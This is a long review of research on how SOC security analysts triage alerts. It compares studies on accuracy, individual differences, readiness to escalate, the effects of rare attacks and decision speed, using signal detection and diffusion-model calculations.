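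Another attack triggered an alert based on a JA3 hash, a fingerprint of how a program sets up an encrypted connection. Harmless programs often share a fingerprint with malware, so the analysts had learned to expect false alarms from these alerts. Two of them dismissed the alert. Analysts using the procedure also expected a false alarm, but they checked the surrounding alerts and found a related one. One of them escalated it with the comment, "It's weird. JA3 is never interesting for us."

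The procedure also led to some needless escalations. One analyst found almost nothing suspicious about a scan, but could not see how the target machine had behaved and escalated the alert to be safe. The procedure group escalated 67 alerts and the other group 47, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

### "No significant effect" of the analyst

Kersten and colleagues also tested whether accuracy depended on which analyst made the decision. They found no significant effect (p = 0.365), and analysts within the same group did not differ significantly in how often they escalated alerts. The researchers concluded that these results were consistent with individual analysts making no difference.

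The results are also consistent with large differences. The test used 200 decisions, of which only 26 were wrong, and it combined attacks with harmless alerts, on which almost everyone did well. It also failed to pick up a difference that Kersten and colleagues themselves considered real. If the procedure improved accuracy, the five analysts who used it were better than the five who did not, yet a test of differences among all ten found nothing. A test that misses a gap of ten percentage points between two halves of the sample cannot rule out differences of a similar size between individuals. (How much of the range is chance is a separate calculation.)

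### Twelve analysts and six real cases

The second experiment used real incidents and more experienced staff. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC that monitors office networks and industrial equipment. Four had worked as SOC analysts for less than six months and the other eight for six months to three years, but most of the 12 had spent over ten years in IT.

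The analysts all received the same six cases, made up of 24 alarms the SOC had handled some weeks earlier. They had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or false alarm and to explain why in their own words. They could use the SOC's SIEM and its database of machines, but could not consult colleagues or AI tools. Moosmann and colleagues took the correct answers from the SOC's own incident records.

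| Case | Correct answer | Right decisions, out of 12 | Valid explanations, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by an internal vulnerability scanner | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic that a firewall rule allows | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked attempt to contact an attacker's server | True alarm | 9 | 5 |
| Routine Windows check of the internet connection | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
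| Repeated WiFi transmissions mistaken for an attack | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script that security software quarantined | True alarm | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72, or 83%. Four people got all six cases right, five got five, two got four and one got three. Seven analysts caught both attacks and five caught one.

Some of this spread comes from unfinished work. Three of the 12 failures were blanks. One of the analysts who scored four answered only four cases, all correctly, and might have been among the best with more time.

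The Windows case may also be mislabelled. Moosmann and colleagues count it as a false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true one, because the machine that produced the traffic should never have done so. Three analysts lost a mark for treating it as real. Without this case, scores run from three to five out of five, and five people have a perfect score.

### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

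The same analysts were much worse at explaining their decisions. Only 22 or 23 of the 60 correct decisions came with a valid explanation (two tables in the paper differ by one). Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts often relied on intuition or habit, or could not put their reasoning into words.

The developer case had the widest gap. Eleven people correctly called it a false alarm, but only one gave the reason, that a firewall rule allowed developers to run such tests. Another wrote "download Ubuntu", meaning that someone was installing a common operating system. That was broadly accurate, but this SOC wants analysts to treat software downloads as true alarms because they can hide malicious activity. The same reasoning would have led to a wrong decision on a similar alert that the developer rule didn't cover.

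Counting only correct decisions would hide this difference between analysts. The four analysts with perfect scores each gave only one or two valid explanations. The analyst who gave the most, four, got only the disputed Windows case wrong. With just six cases, an analyst can score well by guessing or by habit, and explanations give some indication of who would do well on unfamiliar alerts.

Explanations are harder to score than decisions, however. Three researchers judged them and initially agreed 82% of the time. The only valid answer to the developer case was "developer test", which one researcher rejected as too vague and a colleague who knew the SOC accepted. An explanation could not count as valid if the decision was wrong. Moosmann and colleagues also accept that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly, since the job gave them little practice at writing explanations.

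Confidence and experience were poor guides to who would give good explanations. One person with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another who rated their own SOC ability as low gave several sound explanations. One of the three weakest performers finished in 18 minutes and was highly confident, but had not looked at details such as the network addresses. According to Moosmann and colleagues, the best performers differed mainly in method, checking several log fields, comparing them with the database of machines, and looking for patterns rather than single events.

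A sample of 12 people is too small to rule out a moderate link between experience and performance. Nobody in the sample had worked as a SOC analyst for more than three years, so the results don't show how a decade of triage would affect performance. They do suggest that stated confidence and years in IT are poor ways for a manager to identify the best analysts.

### Different analysts, different evidence

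Analysts can reach different decisions because they looked at different evidence or interpreted the same evidence differently. Recording their work step by step helps distinguish the two causes.

In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (2025), Kersten, Beelen and colleagues asked five interns at a SOC to think aloud while they investigated 80 alerts each. The study had the same design as the 2023 experiment, with 178 ordinary alerts and 22 from replayed attacks, divided into sets in the same way, so it is best read as a closer look at similar material, not as independent confirmation. Kersten and colleagues do not say whether any analysts took part in both studies.

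The researchers transcribed all 400 investigations and noted which of the four groups of information the analyst had considered in each.

| Information considered | Attacks | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the alert | 80% | 49% |
| Other alerts, past or surrounding | 50% | 48% |
| Behaviour of the machine and its traffic | 98% | 97% |
| Evidence about the attack or attacker | 89% | 54% |

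Analysts looked at the machine's traffic in nearly every investigation, but they ignored other alerts in half of the attack investigations. In the 2023 experiment, a surrounding alert led analysts to escalate the JA3 case. An analyst who habitually skips checking surrounding alerts will miss attacks of that kind, however well they interpret the traffic.

The five analysts had clear habits. One checked the rule behind the alert in nearly every investigation, while the others often relied on memory. Another would start on a simple scan alert by asking whether the target had replied, hoping to dismiss the alert straight away. A third switched back and forth between websites that rate suspicious addresses and the logs, eight times in one investigation, partly because they opened the wrong log. This analyst was also the only one to look up how often an alert had fired before.

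These analysts had the same training, similar degrees and about three months in the job, so their different habits must have other causes. A SOC that hires from a wider pool may see more variety. But Kersten and colleagues could record only what people said aloud, and experienced analysts may notice familiar details without mentioning them. They also do not report each analyst's accuracy, so the study cannot show which habits lead to better decisions.

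In a follow-up, the researchers gave four new interns a tool that displayed the four groups of information as tabs beside each alert and ran some of the searches automatically. The interns considered the alert's relevance in every investigation, looked at other alerts in 89% of them, and needed fewer steps to investigate an attack. The tool made their searches more complete and more alike, although the interns still moved back and forth between logs and outside websites.

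Analysts who search in similar ways may still reach different decisions. Kersten, Darré and colleagues (2025), in *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts*, describe a very similar trial of the tool with four interns at the Eindhoven SOC, and the two trials may overlap. Each intern judged ten alerts, and each alert went to two interns. All four had the same score, nine out of ten.

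Yet the four mistakes fell on four different alerts, so the two analysts who shared an alert disagreed on 4 of the 20 alerts (20%). Two people answering at random would disagree on about half. One analyst dismissed an attack because the attacker's server was no longer active on the day of the experiment. Another saw malware contacting its server and dismissed it because it "doesn't seem to perform an actual attack". A third recognised that an attack had failed but escalated it anyway, against the SOC's policy. The tool contributed to the fourth mistake because its automatic search covered only 30 minutes on either side of the alert.

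This kind of disagreement matters to an attacker even when analysts are equally good on average, because which attack gets through depends on who is on shift.

Recordings of more experienced people also show different approaches. Zhong, Yen and colleagues (2015), in *An integrated computer-aided cognitive task analysis method for tracing cyber-attack analysis processes*, built software that automatically captured analysts' actions and collected their own reports of their thinking. They used it in a laboratory with 13 full-time professional analysts and 17 doctoral students in cyber security. Kersten and colleagues (2023) cite this work as evidence that analysts use different strategies to explore the same kind of data and form different hypotheses to investigate. The recordings concern how people work, so they provide little evidence about how much accuracy varies.

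Such differences can also end up in software. In *Automate Cybersecurity Data Triage by Leveraging Human Analysts' Cognitive Process*, Zhong, Yen and colleagues (2016) aimed to generate automatic triage rules from recordings of analysts at work. These rules can only be as good as the analysts' work, so if the analysts habitually skip a check, the rules may omit it too.

### Comparison with the laboratory

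The table below compares the field results with those of Layman and Roden's volunteers, most of whom were students. The means and standard deviations are for individual hit rates. Moosmann and colleagues' figures count a blank as a miss.

| Group | People | Attacks per person | Mean hit rate | SD | Range of hit rates | Range of share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layman and Roden, 50% harmless | 25 | 25 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.31–1.00 | 0.50–0.92 |
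| Layman and Roden, 86% harmless | 26 | 7 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.29–1.00 | 0.48–0.98 |
| Kersten and colleagues, no procedure | 5 | 8–11 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.38–0.89 | 0.70–0.90 |
| Kersten and colleagues, procedure | 5 | 8–11 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.90–0.95 |
| Moosmann and colleagues | 12 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.50–1.00 |

Hit rates varied about as much among analysts without a procedure as among the volunteers. The analysts' range is narrower, but five people usually span a narrower range than 25, so the standard deviation is the fairer comparison. Selection and training had not obviously made these analysts more alike at catching attacks, although all of them were new to the job. Only the group with the procedure had a clearly smaller spread. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, since people who catch nearly every attack have little room to differ.

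The working analysts did much better than Layman and Roden's volunteers on harmless alerts. The volunteers escalated roughly a quarter of them, while both groups in Kersten and colleagues' study escalated about 5% of those with labels. In Moosmann and colleagues' experiment, analysts wrongly called a harmless case a true alarm 5 times out of 48.

This may be because the two studies used different kinds of alerts, rather than because professionals are better at recognising harmless activity. Most of the harmless alerts in the Eindhoven experiment were scans, which an analyst can often dismiss after seeing that the target never replied. In Layman and Roden's task, harmless and hostile alerts had the same form, and people had to weigh several facts to tell them apart.

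It is fairer to compare students and analysts on the same alerts. Kersten and colleagues did this on a small scale when they tested their support tool on three of the analysts' alerts with 54 students from the master's course that supplies some of the SOC's interns. The 24 students who used the tool averaged 72% correct. The interns, who had the same tool and about two months at the SOC, got five of their six decisions on these alerts right and worked faster than the typical student. This is consistent with even brief experience being helpful, but six decisions are too few to establish it.

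None of these experiments allowed analysts to ask for help. In Moosmann and colleagues' questionnaire, 92% said they consulted colleagues when unsure, and a SOC where people do this will probably make more consistent decisions than its analysts would alone. But participants also knew that researchers were watching and that some alerts might be attacks, so an analyst at the end of a night shift with hundreds of alerts left may do worse than they did.

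### Why field studies are small

Moosmann and colleagues cite an industry survey that found a SOC typically has only 2 to 10 staff, so their 12 participants would outnumber the whole team at most SOCs. The SOC in the think-aloud study had seven permanent employees, four of whom monitored alerts, plus a few interns each semester. Ghifiardi and Rachman's study, which bears on whether analysts differ in discernment or caution, also had only four analysts.

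Recruitment is as difficult here as in the laboratory because the work is sensitive. Moosmann and colleagues searched for earlier research in which SOC staff triaged alerts and explained their decisions. They found 55 papers with user studies, but only 14 stated that all participants were SOC professionals. The closest match to their own work was the Eindhoven trial with four interns.

Analysts' time also limits how many alerts a study can cover. Moosmann and colleagues needed about three hours per person to cover six cases, including preparation and questionnaires. In Eindhoven, ten analysts spent an estimated 133 hours on triage, but the researchers could score only a quarter of their decisions because one senior analyst had to supply the labels.

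Researchers could study more analysts by pooling several SOCs, but SOCs differ in their customers, tools and rules about what to escalate. For example, only some escalate policy violations. An analyst who follows one SOC's rules could therefore score badly on another's alerts. To compare people across SOCs, researchers would need to give everyone the same alerts, background on the network and definition of an attack.

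## Do analysts differ in discernment or in readiness to escalate?

An analyst who escalates more alerts than a colleague may be better at spotting attacks, or may simply want less evidence before escalating. To separate these explanations, researchers need each analyst's hit rate and false-alarm rate on the same alerts. Analysts in the Eindhoven field experiment escalated between 7 and 15 of their 80 alerts, but they raised so few false alarms on the labelled ones that the results can't be used to distinguish caution from weak judgement. Another study tested working analysts on thousands of alerts.

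### Three analysts and the same 2,000 alerts

Ghifiardi and Rachman built programs that pick out the alerts a SOC should examine first. To see whether this helped analysts, they asked four at an Indonesian telecommunications company to triage old alerts from the company's network. The analysts marked each alert "Escalate", "Dismiss" or "Needs More Info" without seeing the original verdict. Three of them (A1, A2 and A4) judged the same 2,000 alerts, randomly sampled from those the programs had not ranked highly.

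A1 escalated 62.2% of the alerts, A4 24.2% and A2 17.2%. To measure how far they agreed on individual alerts, Ghifiardi and Rachman used Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A2 and A4 both escalated few alerts, so they would have agreed on about 67% of all alerts even if each had chosen at random which ones to escalate. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The average kappa for the three analysts was −0.021.

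The published precision and hit rate are enough to work out the false-alarm rates. By the company's records, 49.6% of the alerts, or about 992, were threats. A1 escalated 1,244 alerts with a precision of 0.797, so about 991 were hits and 253 were false alarms. Dividing 253 by the 1,008 harmless alerts gives a false-alarm rate of 0.25. The table repeats this calculation for all three analysts and counts every alert they did not escalate as dismissed.

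| Analyst | Escalated | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1,244 | 991 | 253 | 0.999 | 0.25 | 3.8 | −1.2 |
| A2 | 345 | 48 | 297 | 0.048 | 0.29 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| A4 | 485 | 249 | 236 | 0.251 | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Unequal escalation rates alone do not reveal a difference in bias. A1 escalated 759 more alerts than A4, but 742 of the extra ones were threats, so the higher count does not show that A1 was too quick to escalate. A1's false-alarm rate was also close to the others', and A2, who escalated least, had the highest.

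Measured from the centre of the harmless curve, the thresholds of A1, A2 and A4 were 0.67, 0.54 and 0.73 standard deviations, so all three analysts had similar false-alarm rates. The values of c run from −1.2 to 1.1, but c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the harmless and attack curves, which moves when d′ changes. When d′ differs this much between people, c is a poor guide to how readily they escalate.

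### Rules instead of case-by-case judgement

Ordinary differences in skill are unlikely to explain these results. Someone with no skill would have a d′ of about zero, like A4. A2 escalated 29% of the harmless alerts and only 5% of the threats, a difference too consistent across 2,000 alerts to be bad luck. A2 must have noticed a difference between the two kinds of alert but interpreted it in the opposite way to the earlier analysts, whose verdicts served as the correct answers.

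On another queue of 826 alerts, however, A2 escalated 50, all of them threats, which gives a d′ of about 2.1 after the usual correction for a false-alarm rate of zero. Skill does not normally reverse between two sessions, so A2 probably followed a rule that suited this queue and failed on the other.

A2 may also have understood "escalate" differently, for example by reserving it for threats that still needed action. The calculation above counts a threat as missed when an analyst chose the third answer, "Needs More Info", although that analyst had not missed it. Ghifiardi and Rachman do not report how often the analysts chose this answer. If the analysts often chose it for real threats, the true hit rates were higher.

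The pace of the work also suggests that analysts applied rules. Sessions lasted about 45 minutes, an average of 1.35 seconds for each of 2,000 alerts. Nobody can investigate an alert in that time, so the analysts must have judged alerts at a glance or handled similar ones in batches. Many alerts were nearly identical. The researchers described each one by seven properties, such as its category, the direction of the traffic and the time of day, and found only 503 different combinations among 74,909 alerts. An analyst could therefore decide hundreds of alerts with a single rule about a common combination.

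The clearest sign of this comes from a fourth analyst, A3, who agreed with the earlier verdict on every alert in a queue of 3,027, at less than a second per alert. Case-by-case judgement would almost certainly have produced a few disagreements. A3 probably applied the same rule as the earlier analysts. That rule could have been based on the category the SIEM had assigned to each alert, which Ghifiardi and Rachman found predicted the earlier verdict almost perfectly.

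A high d′ in this study therefore shows that an analyst followed the SOC's customs, which may have been wrong. The labels are also reported inconsistently. Ghifiardi and Rachman describe one queue of 149 alerts as consisting entirely of threats, but their table of analyst results gives its share of threats as 39.6%, and they do not explain the discrepancy. The study is good evidence that colleagues can apply very different rules to the same alerts, but its exact d′ values deserve little trust.

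### Closer agreement on selected queues

Analysts agreed more on the queues that a program had selected. Kappa was 0.588 for A2 and A3 on one queue and 0.422 for A1 and A3 on another. Ghifiardi and Rachman conclude that well-ranked queues make triage more consistent. They may be right, but the analysts changed as well as the alerts. A3 was in both pairs but never saw the random sample, while A4 saw the random sample but was in neither pair.

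In these queues, the analysts' disagreements look more like differences in readiness to escalate than in discernment. In the first queue, A2 escalated 50 alerts and A3 escalated 110, and neither raised a false alarm. The published kappa matches the value we would get if A3 escalated all 50 of the alerts that A2 did. In the second queue, A1 and A3 both caught every threat, but A1 also escalated 932 of the 1,716 harmless alerts.

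In each pair, one analyst escalated everything the other did, plus other alerts. This pattern would arise if both analysts ranked alerts in the same order but set different thresholds, or if one used a broader version of the other's rule. A1's readiness to escalate also varied, since the false-alarm rate was 0.54 on this queue and 0.25 on the random sample.

### When attacks are rare

About half the alerts in that study were threats. Attacks are much rarer in most SOCs, and their rarity can change how people decide.

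Dutt, Ahn and colleagues, in *Modeling the Effects of Base-rates on Cyber Threat Detection Performance*, trained 38 people on a simple intrusion detection task. Each round contained 25 network events, one every four seconds. An event was a threat if someone outside the company had started it and the detection system had raised an alert about it, but participants had to discover this rule themselves. Over ten training rounds, one group saw 3 threats per round and the other 13. Both groups then did a final round with 8 threats.

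In that round, the group used to frequent threats caught 81% of the threats and the group used to rare threats caught 37%. Their false-alarm rates were 8% and 4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These averages imply a c of about 0.3 for the first group and 1.0 for the second, so the second group was more reluctant to flag threats. They also imply a d′ of about 2.3 for the first group and 1.4 for the second, so the second group was also worse at telling threats from harmless activity.

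The notes participants wrote after each training round about how they had decided help explain the gap in d′. People who saw 130 threats in training often mentioned outside users and alerts, the two parts of the definition, while those who saw only 30 relied more on whether the word "malicious" appeared in the description, an unreliable clue. The feedback gave totals without identifying the threats. When Dutt and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the decisions, the thresholds for the two groups were almost the same, but the weights given to the clues differed.

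When threats were rare, people therefore became less able to recognise them. SOC analysts who have seldom seen a real attack could have the same problem, and telling them to escalate more readily would not fully solve it.

Results differ in experiments where people already know what they are looking for. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical images and simulated airport baggage. Each compared a condition with rare targets (in 1–30% of images) to one with targets in 40–60% of images.

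Rarity raised the threshold c by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1) but had no reliable effect on d′ (a difference of 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). These standard deviations measure variation among participants, so changing the base rate moved thresholds by more than the typical difference between two people in the same experiment. Radiologists and airport screeners shifted about as much as novices. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign that researchers left weaker results unpublished.

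The shift was larger when an experiment told people after every image whether they were right, which constantly reminded them that targets were rare. Without feedback, the shift was smaller, and Caruso and colleagues describe some classification tasks in which people moved the other way and began to count doubtful items as targets. Layman and Roden's volunteers received no feedback, and their average rates imply only a small shift in c, from about −0.1 when half the alerts were harmless to 0.1 when 86% were.

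Speed (2015) points out in *Visual search in operational environments* that working analysts seldom learn immediately whether a decision was correct. Their thresholds may therefore shift less than those of people in many laboratory experiments. The feedback they do get is probably lopsided, because a senior colleague can complain about a needless escalation, while a missed attack may never be discovered. This could teach analysts to escalate less, especially if their senior colleagues are impatient, but none of these studies tested that.

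### Caution or giving up early?

A person can also seem cautious because they stop looking too soon. Caruso and colleagues describe two thresholds in visual search: how much evidence a person needs to call something a target, and how long they search before answering "no". Calculating c from hits and false alarms does not separate the two.

In an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, 58 people each searched 1,000 displays for a perfect letter T among similar shapes (Speed, Wooy and colleagues, 2018, *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science*). Depending on the group, 1, 10, 100 or 500 of the displays contained a T, and the last display always did. Of the 14 people whose only T was in the last display, one found it.

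But people leaned towards "no target" even when half the displays contained one, and they found only about half of those targets, so rarity cannot explain this. Many participants may have given up before they reached the T. If so, they needed to search for longer, and a lower standard of evidence would not have helped. Nobody in the group with 100 targets found the last one, which the researchers could not explain.

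Analysts can also quit early during triage. Some of the Eindhoven analysts dismissed an attack after checking a single fact. Their c values would class them as cautious about escalating, yet they might have escalated the alert if they had looked at the ones around it.

In a second Sandia experiment with a more realistic task, Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021, *Characterizing Human Performance*) showed people videos of alarms at a simulated facility and asked whether an attacker or something harmless, such as an animal, had set them off. Response bias changed as expected when attacks became rarer. However, only 12 people took part, none of them recruited as security professionals, and the attacks were too easy to spot.

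*Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock's experiment with malicious emails, is closer to a SOC's work. People missed a larger share of attacks when attacks were rarer. They call this a "prevalence paradox", because better automatic filters make the remaining attacks rarer and so easier to miss. When attacks were rarest, each person saw only about three, too few to measure an individual's threshold.

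### The cost of errors and the effect of a warning

How cautious people should be about reporting threats depends on what each error costs. Dutt and colleagues paid participants the same amount for every correct answer and deducted the same amount for every wrong one. With these payoffs and a d′ of 1.4, the best c would have been about 1.4 at the training rate of 3 threats in 25, and about 0.5 in the final round. The group trained on rare threats had a c of about 1.0 in the final round, which was too cautious for the new conditions. They had probably carried over some of that caution from training.

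Most SOCs would regard a missed attack as far worse than a needless escalation. Stressing this to analysts should lower their thresholds for escalating, but perhaps not by enough. In the experiment reported in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

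Analysts also take part in exercises in which they know that someone will attack, which could make them readier to escalate than on an ordinary shift, but the evidence on expectations is mixed. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features*, a study of how people spot counterfeits, discusses an experiment by Lau and Huang, who told participants, sometimes falsely, that targets would be frequent or rare. Errors depended on how common the targets were, and the instructions made no difference. Participants may not have believed what they were told, and later work by Godwin and colleagues suggests that both experience and expectation matter.

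Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short run of frequent targets, with feedback, left people readier to say "yes" later, when targets were rare. A practice session full of attacks might therefore change defenders' thresholds more than an announcement that an exercise has begun. Two defenders with the same usual threshold could also respond differently to the announcement if one takes it seriously and the other doesn't.

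### Is readiness to escalate a personal trait?

These influences act on everyone, but some people may be more cautious than others in any conditions. *Investigating Cyber Performance* (Cole, 2021), a doctoral thesis on what makes a good analyst, reviews evidence from memory research. In experiments by Kantner and Lindsay, participants said whether they had seen an item before, and those who readily said "yes" in one test tended to do so in the next. Cole notes that research on security analysts has hardly examined response bias.

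Research on phishing provides another clue. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, people who were more accurate on phishing emails tended to be less accurate on genuine ones (a correlation of −0.29). The correlation would be negative if people differed only in readiness to distrust an email, and positive if they differed only in discernment, because better judges would do better on both kinds of email.

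Under the standard model, if d′ and c are unrelated, the correlation is negative when the standard deviation of c across people is more than half that of d′. The people in this group therefore differed substantially in bias. But they were handling email, and the result does not show that the same people would be equally suspicious a month later.

Cole also tested 16 people with experience of intrusion detection systems. Each judged 40 alerts, only two of which were attacks, so Cole could not calculate a meaningful d′ or c for each person. False-alarm rates ranged from 0 to 0.65 and averaged 0.32. People who used the alert-investigation tools more raised fewer false alarms (a correlation of −0.54), which suggests that some of the high rates came from limited investigation rather than a willingness to escalate on weak evidence. This interpretation is tentative because the sample was small and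 Cole examined many correlations.

Experience does not seem to make people uniformly more cautious. In Ben-Asher and Gonzalez's experiment, as reported by Cole, security professionals caught 55% of malicious events with a false-alarm rate of 15%, a d′ of 1.18. Novices caught 45%, with a d′ of 0.78. These figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 18% for the novices and a c of about 0.5 for both groups, so the professionals were about as cautious as the novices when judging single events.

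When deciding whether a whole sequence of events was an attack, however, novices declared one after detecting fewer malicious events than professionals did. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez suggest that professionals waited longer because they knew the consequences of a wrong decision. Conditions also differed, since the professionals did a shorter version of the task online. Still, if people can be equally cautious about single events but differ over a sequence, a single measure of an analyst's caution may not predict much. To establish a stable trait, researchers would have to test the same analysts at least twice on comparable alerts, which none of these studies of security work did.

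### What confidence ratings would add

Even with good data, one hit rate and one false-alarm rate per analyst may not be enough to tell whether two analysts differ in discernment. According to a US National Academies appendix on detection, the answer depends on the model used to calculate it. One alternative to the bell curves is the high-threshold model, in which a person either detects an attack with certainty or guesses. In that model, the share of attacks truly detected is (H − F)/(1 − F), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate.

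Analysts A and B in the earlier example had the same d′ and differed only in caution. Under the high-threshold model, their detection shares are 86% and 67%, which would make A clearly better.

Confidence ratings help choose between the models. Suppose an analyst rates 100 attacks and 100 harmless alerts on a four-point scale. Each rating can then serve as a threshold, with its own hit and false-alarm rates.

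| Rating | Attacks | Harmless alerts | H at this rating or above | F at this rating or above | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surely an attack | 50 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Probably an attack | 25 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.52 | 0.08 |
| Probably harmless | 15 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Surely harmless | 10 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | – |

The high-threshold model predicts a straight line when H is plotted against F, and the bell-curve model predicts a curve. The points in this example form a curve. d′ also falls as the threshold becomes more lenient, which suggests that the attack bell curve is wider than the harmless one, here about 1.3 times as wide.

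When the plotted points are joined by straight lines, the area under them is 0.83. This is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen harmless alert, with ties counted as half. Two analysts could both give these ratings, but one might escalate only the sure cases while the other also escalates the probable ones. Their hit rates would be 50% and 75%, but the area would be 0.83 for both, so they would differ only in readiness to escalate.

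Ratings would also have clarified the result for A2. If A2 had confidently rated the threats as harmless, a contrary rule would be the likely explanation. If A2 had given most of the missed threats middling ratings, it would probably have been because A2 was unsure about them and wanted more information.

The method works even with overconfident analysts, because the area under the curve depends only on whether each person gives higher ratings to attacks than to harmless alerts. Moosmann and colleagues found that stated confidence was a poor guide to which analysts gave good explanations, but that finding compares analysts with one another. The method works less well for an analyst who feels sure about everything, because nearly all the ratings fall at the ends of the scale and the curve has few useful points. Researchers could instead ask such a person to triage similar sets of alerts under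 two instructions, once escalating anything doubtful and once escalating only clear attacks.

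## How much do analysts differ in speed, and what does speed cost?

Two analysts who would reach the same verdict on every alert can differ greatly in how well they protect a network if one takes twice as long as the other. Hit rates and false-alarm rates don't show this difference because they cover only the alerts an analyst has judged.

### The fastest and slowest volunteers

Layman and Roden measured how long each volunteer took to work through the alerts. Everyone in a group judged the same set, so differences in time within a group came from the volunteers rather than the alerts.

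| Group | Fastest (min) | Median (min) | Mean (min) | Slowest (min) | SD (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% harmless | 8.0 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 21.8 | 3.5 |
| 86% harmless | 11.2 | 18.8 | 19.3 | 31.1 | 5.6 |

In both groups, the slowest person took nearly three times as long as the fastest. More typical differences were smaller. A person one standard deviation slower than average took 1.7 or 1.8 times as long as a person one standard deviation faster than average.

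The median time was 40% longer in the 86% group. Layman and Roden suggest that people spend more effort checking alerts from an unreliable detector, or that this group saw too few attacks to learn what one looked like. The groups' different backgrounds may also have contributed. Volunteers sped up during the session, through either practice or fatigue.

Working analysts have more ways to differ in speed, because they must search for the evidence and decide when to stop looking.

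### Why average times mislead

Triage times are skewed because they can't fall below zero, but a difficult alert can take hours. If an analyst spends 2 minutes on each of nine alerts and 40 minutes on a tenth, the median is 2 minutes but the mean is 5.8, far longer than most of the alerts took.

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that picks out the facts most relevant to an alert. Thirteen people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before, took an average of 187 seconds per alert without the tool and 142 seconds with it. The standard deviations were 120 and 108 seconds. The times must be skewed, because a bell curve with these averages and standard deviations would put about 6% of the times without the tool and 9% of the times with it below zero.

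Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing medians or by taking the logarithm of each time. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the gap between 2 and 4 minutes is the same size as the gap between 10 and 20. A logarithmic scale suits Layman and Roden's results. In the 50% group, the slowest person was 8.4 minutes above the median and the fastest was 5.4 minutes below it, but the two gaps are almost the same as ratios. The slowest person took 1.6 times as long as the median, and the median was 1.7 times the fastest time.

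The mean, however, is the right figure for planning a shift. The analyst in the example above needs 58 minutes for ten alerts, and a manager who multiplied the median by ten would allow only 20 minutes.

### Slow because careful, or slow because unsure

Taking longer over a decision usually makes it more accurate, because there is time to collect more evidence. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. It applies to one person working at different speeds, so the slowest analysts are not necessarily the most accurate. Some analysts are slow because they demand a lot of evidence, and others because they find the evidence hard to read.

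The diffusion model, a standard tool in research on decisions, separates these two causes. It treats a decision as a path that starts midway between two boundaries, "attack" and "harmless". Each new piece of evidence pushes the path one way or the other, with a general drift towards the right answer, and the analyst decides when the path reaches a boundary. The distance to each boundary, a, is the amount of evidence the analyst wants. The drift rate, v, is how quickly the evidence points the analyst towards the right answer. If the random part of the movement has a standard deviation of 1 over one minute, then

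chance of a correct decision = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average time in minutes = (a/v) × tanh(av),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The table applies these formulas to three invented analysts.

| Analyst | a | v | Average time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 min | 95% |
| Careful | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 min | 98% |
| Unsure | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 min | 82% |

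The careful and unsure analysts take the same time, so a manager who recorded only speed could not tell them apart. Lowering a from 2.0 to 1.5 would reduce the careful analyst's accuracy by only 3 percentage points, but lowering it from 1.5 to 1.0 would reduce the unsure analyst's accuracy by 9 points, to 73%. The unsure analyst therefore needs training or clearer information rather than a deadline.

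Researchers who fit this model usually add a fixed time for reading and typing, so that they don't mistake clumsiness with the search tool for uncertainty. They also need the time and outcome of many decisions by each analyst. The model works best for decisions that take a second or two. It is only a rough guide to triage, because an analyst who stops to query a log receives evidence in batches.

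Security studies offer little evidence on whether faster analysts are less accurate. Layman and Roden do not report whether their slower volunteers were more accurate, although they published the data needed to check. Roden found lower hit rates among the quickest quarter, which is what a low boundary would produce. Two of Moosmann and colleagues' analysts also fit the trade-off. One of the three weakest used only 18 of the 30 minutes, while another ran out of time but got every completed case right. But two people are weak evidence, and because of the time limit, we don't know how long the slowest would have taken.

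Consulting colleagues also seems to trade speed for accuracy. In *The Insider Threat to Cybersecurity*, Kelly (2017) asked 48 people with top-secret clearance to judge whether employees posed a threat to their own organisation. Teamwork made them slightly more accurate but significantly slower.

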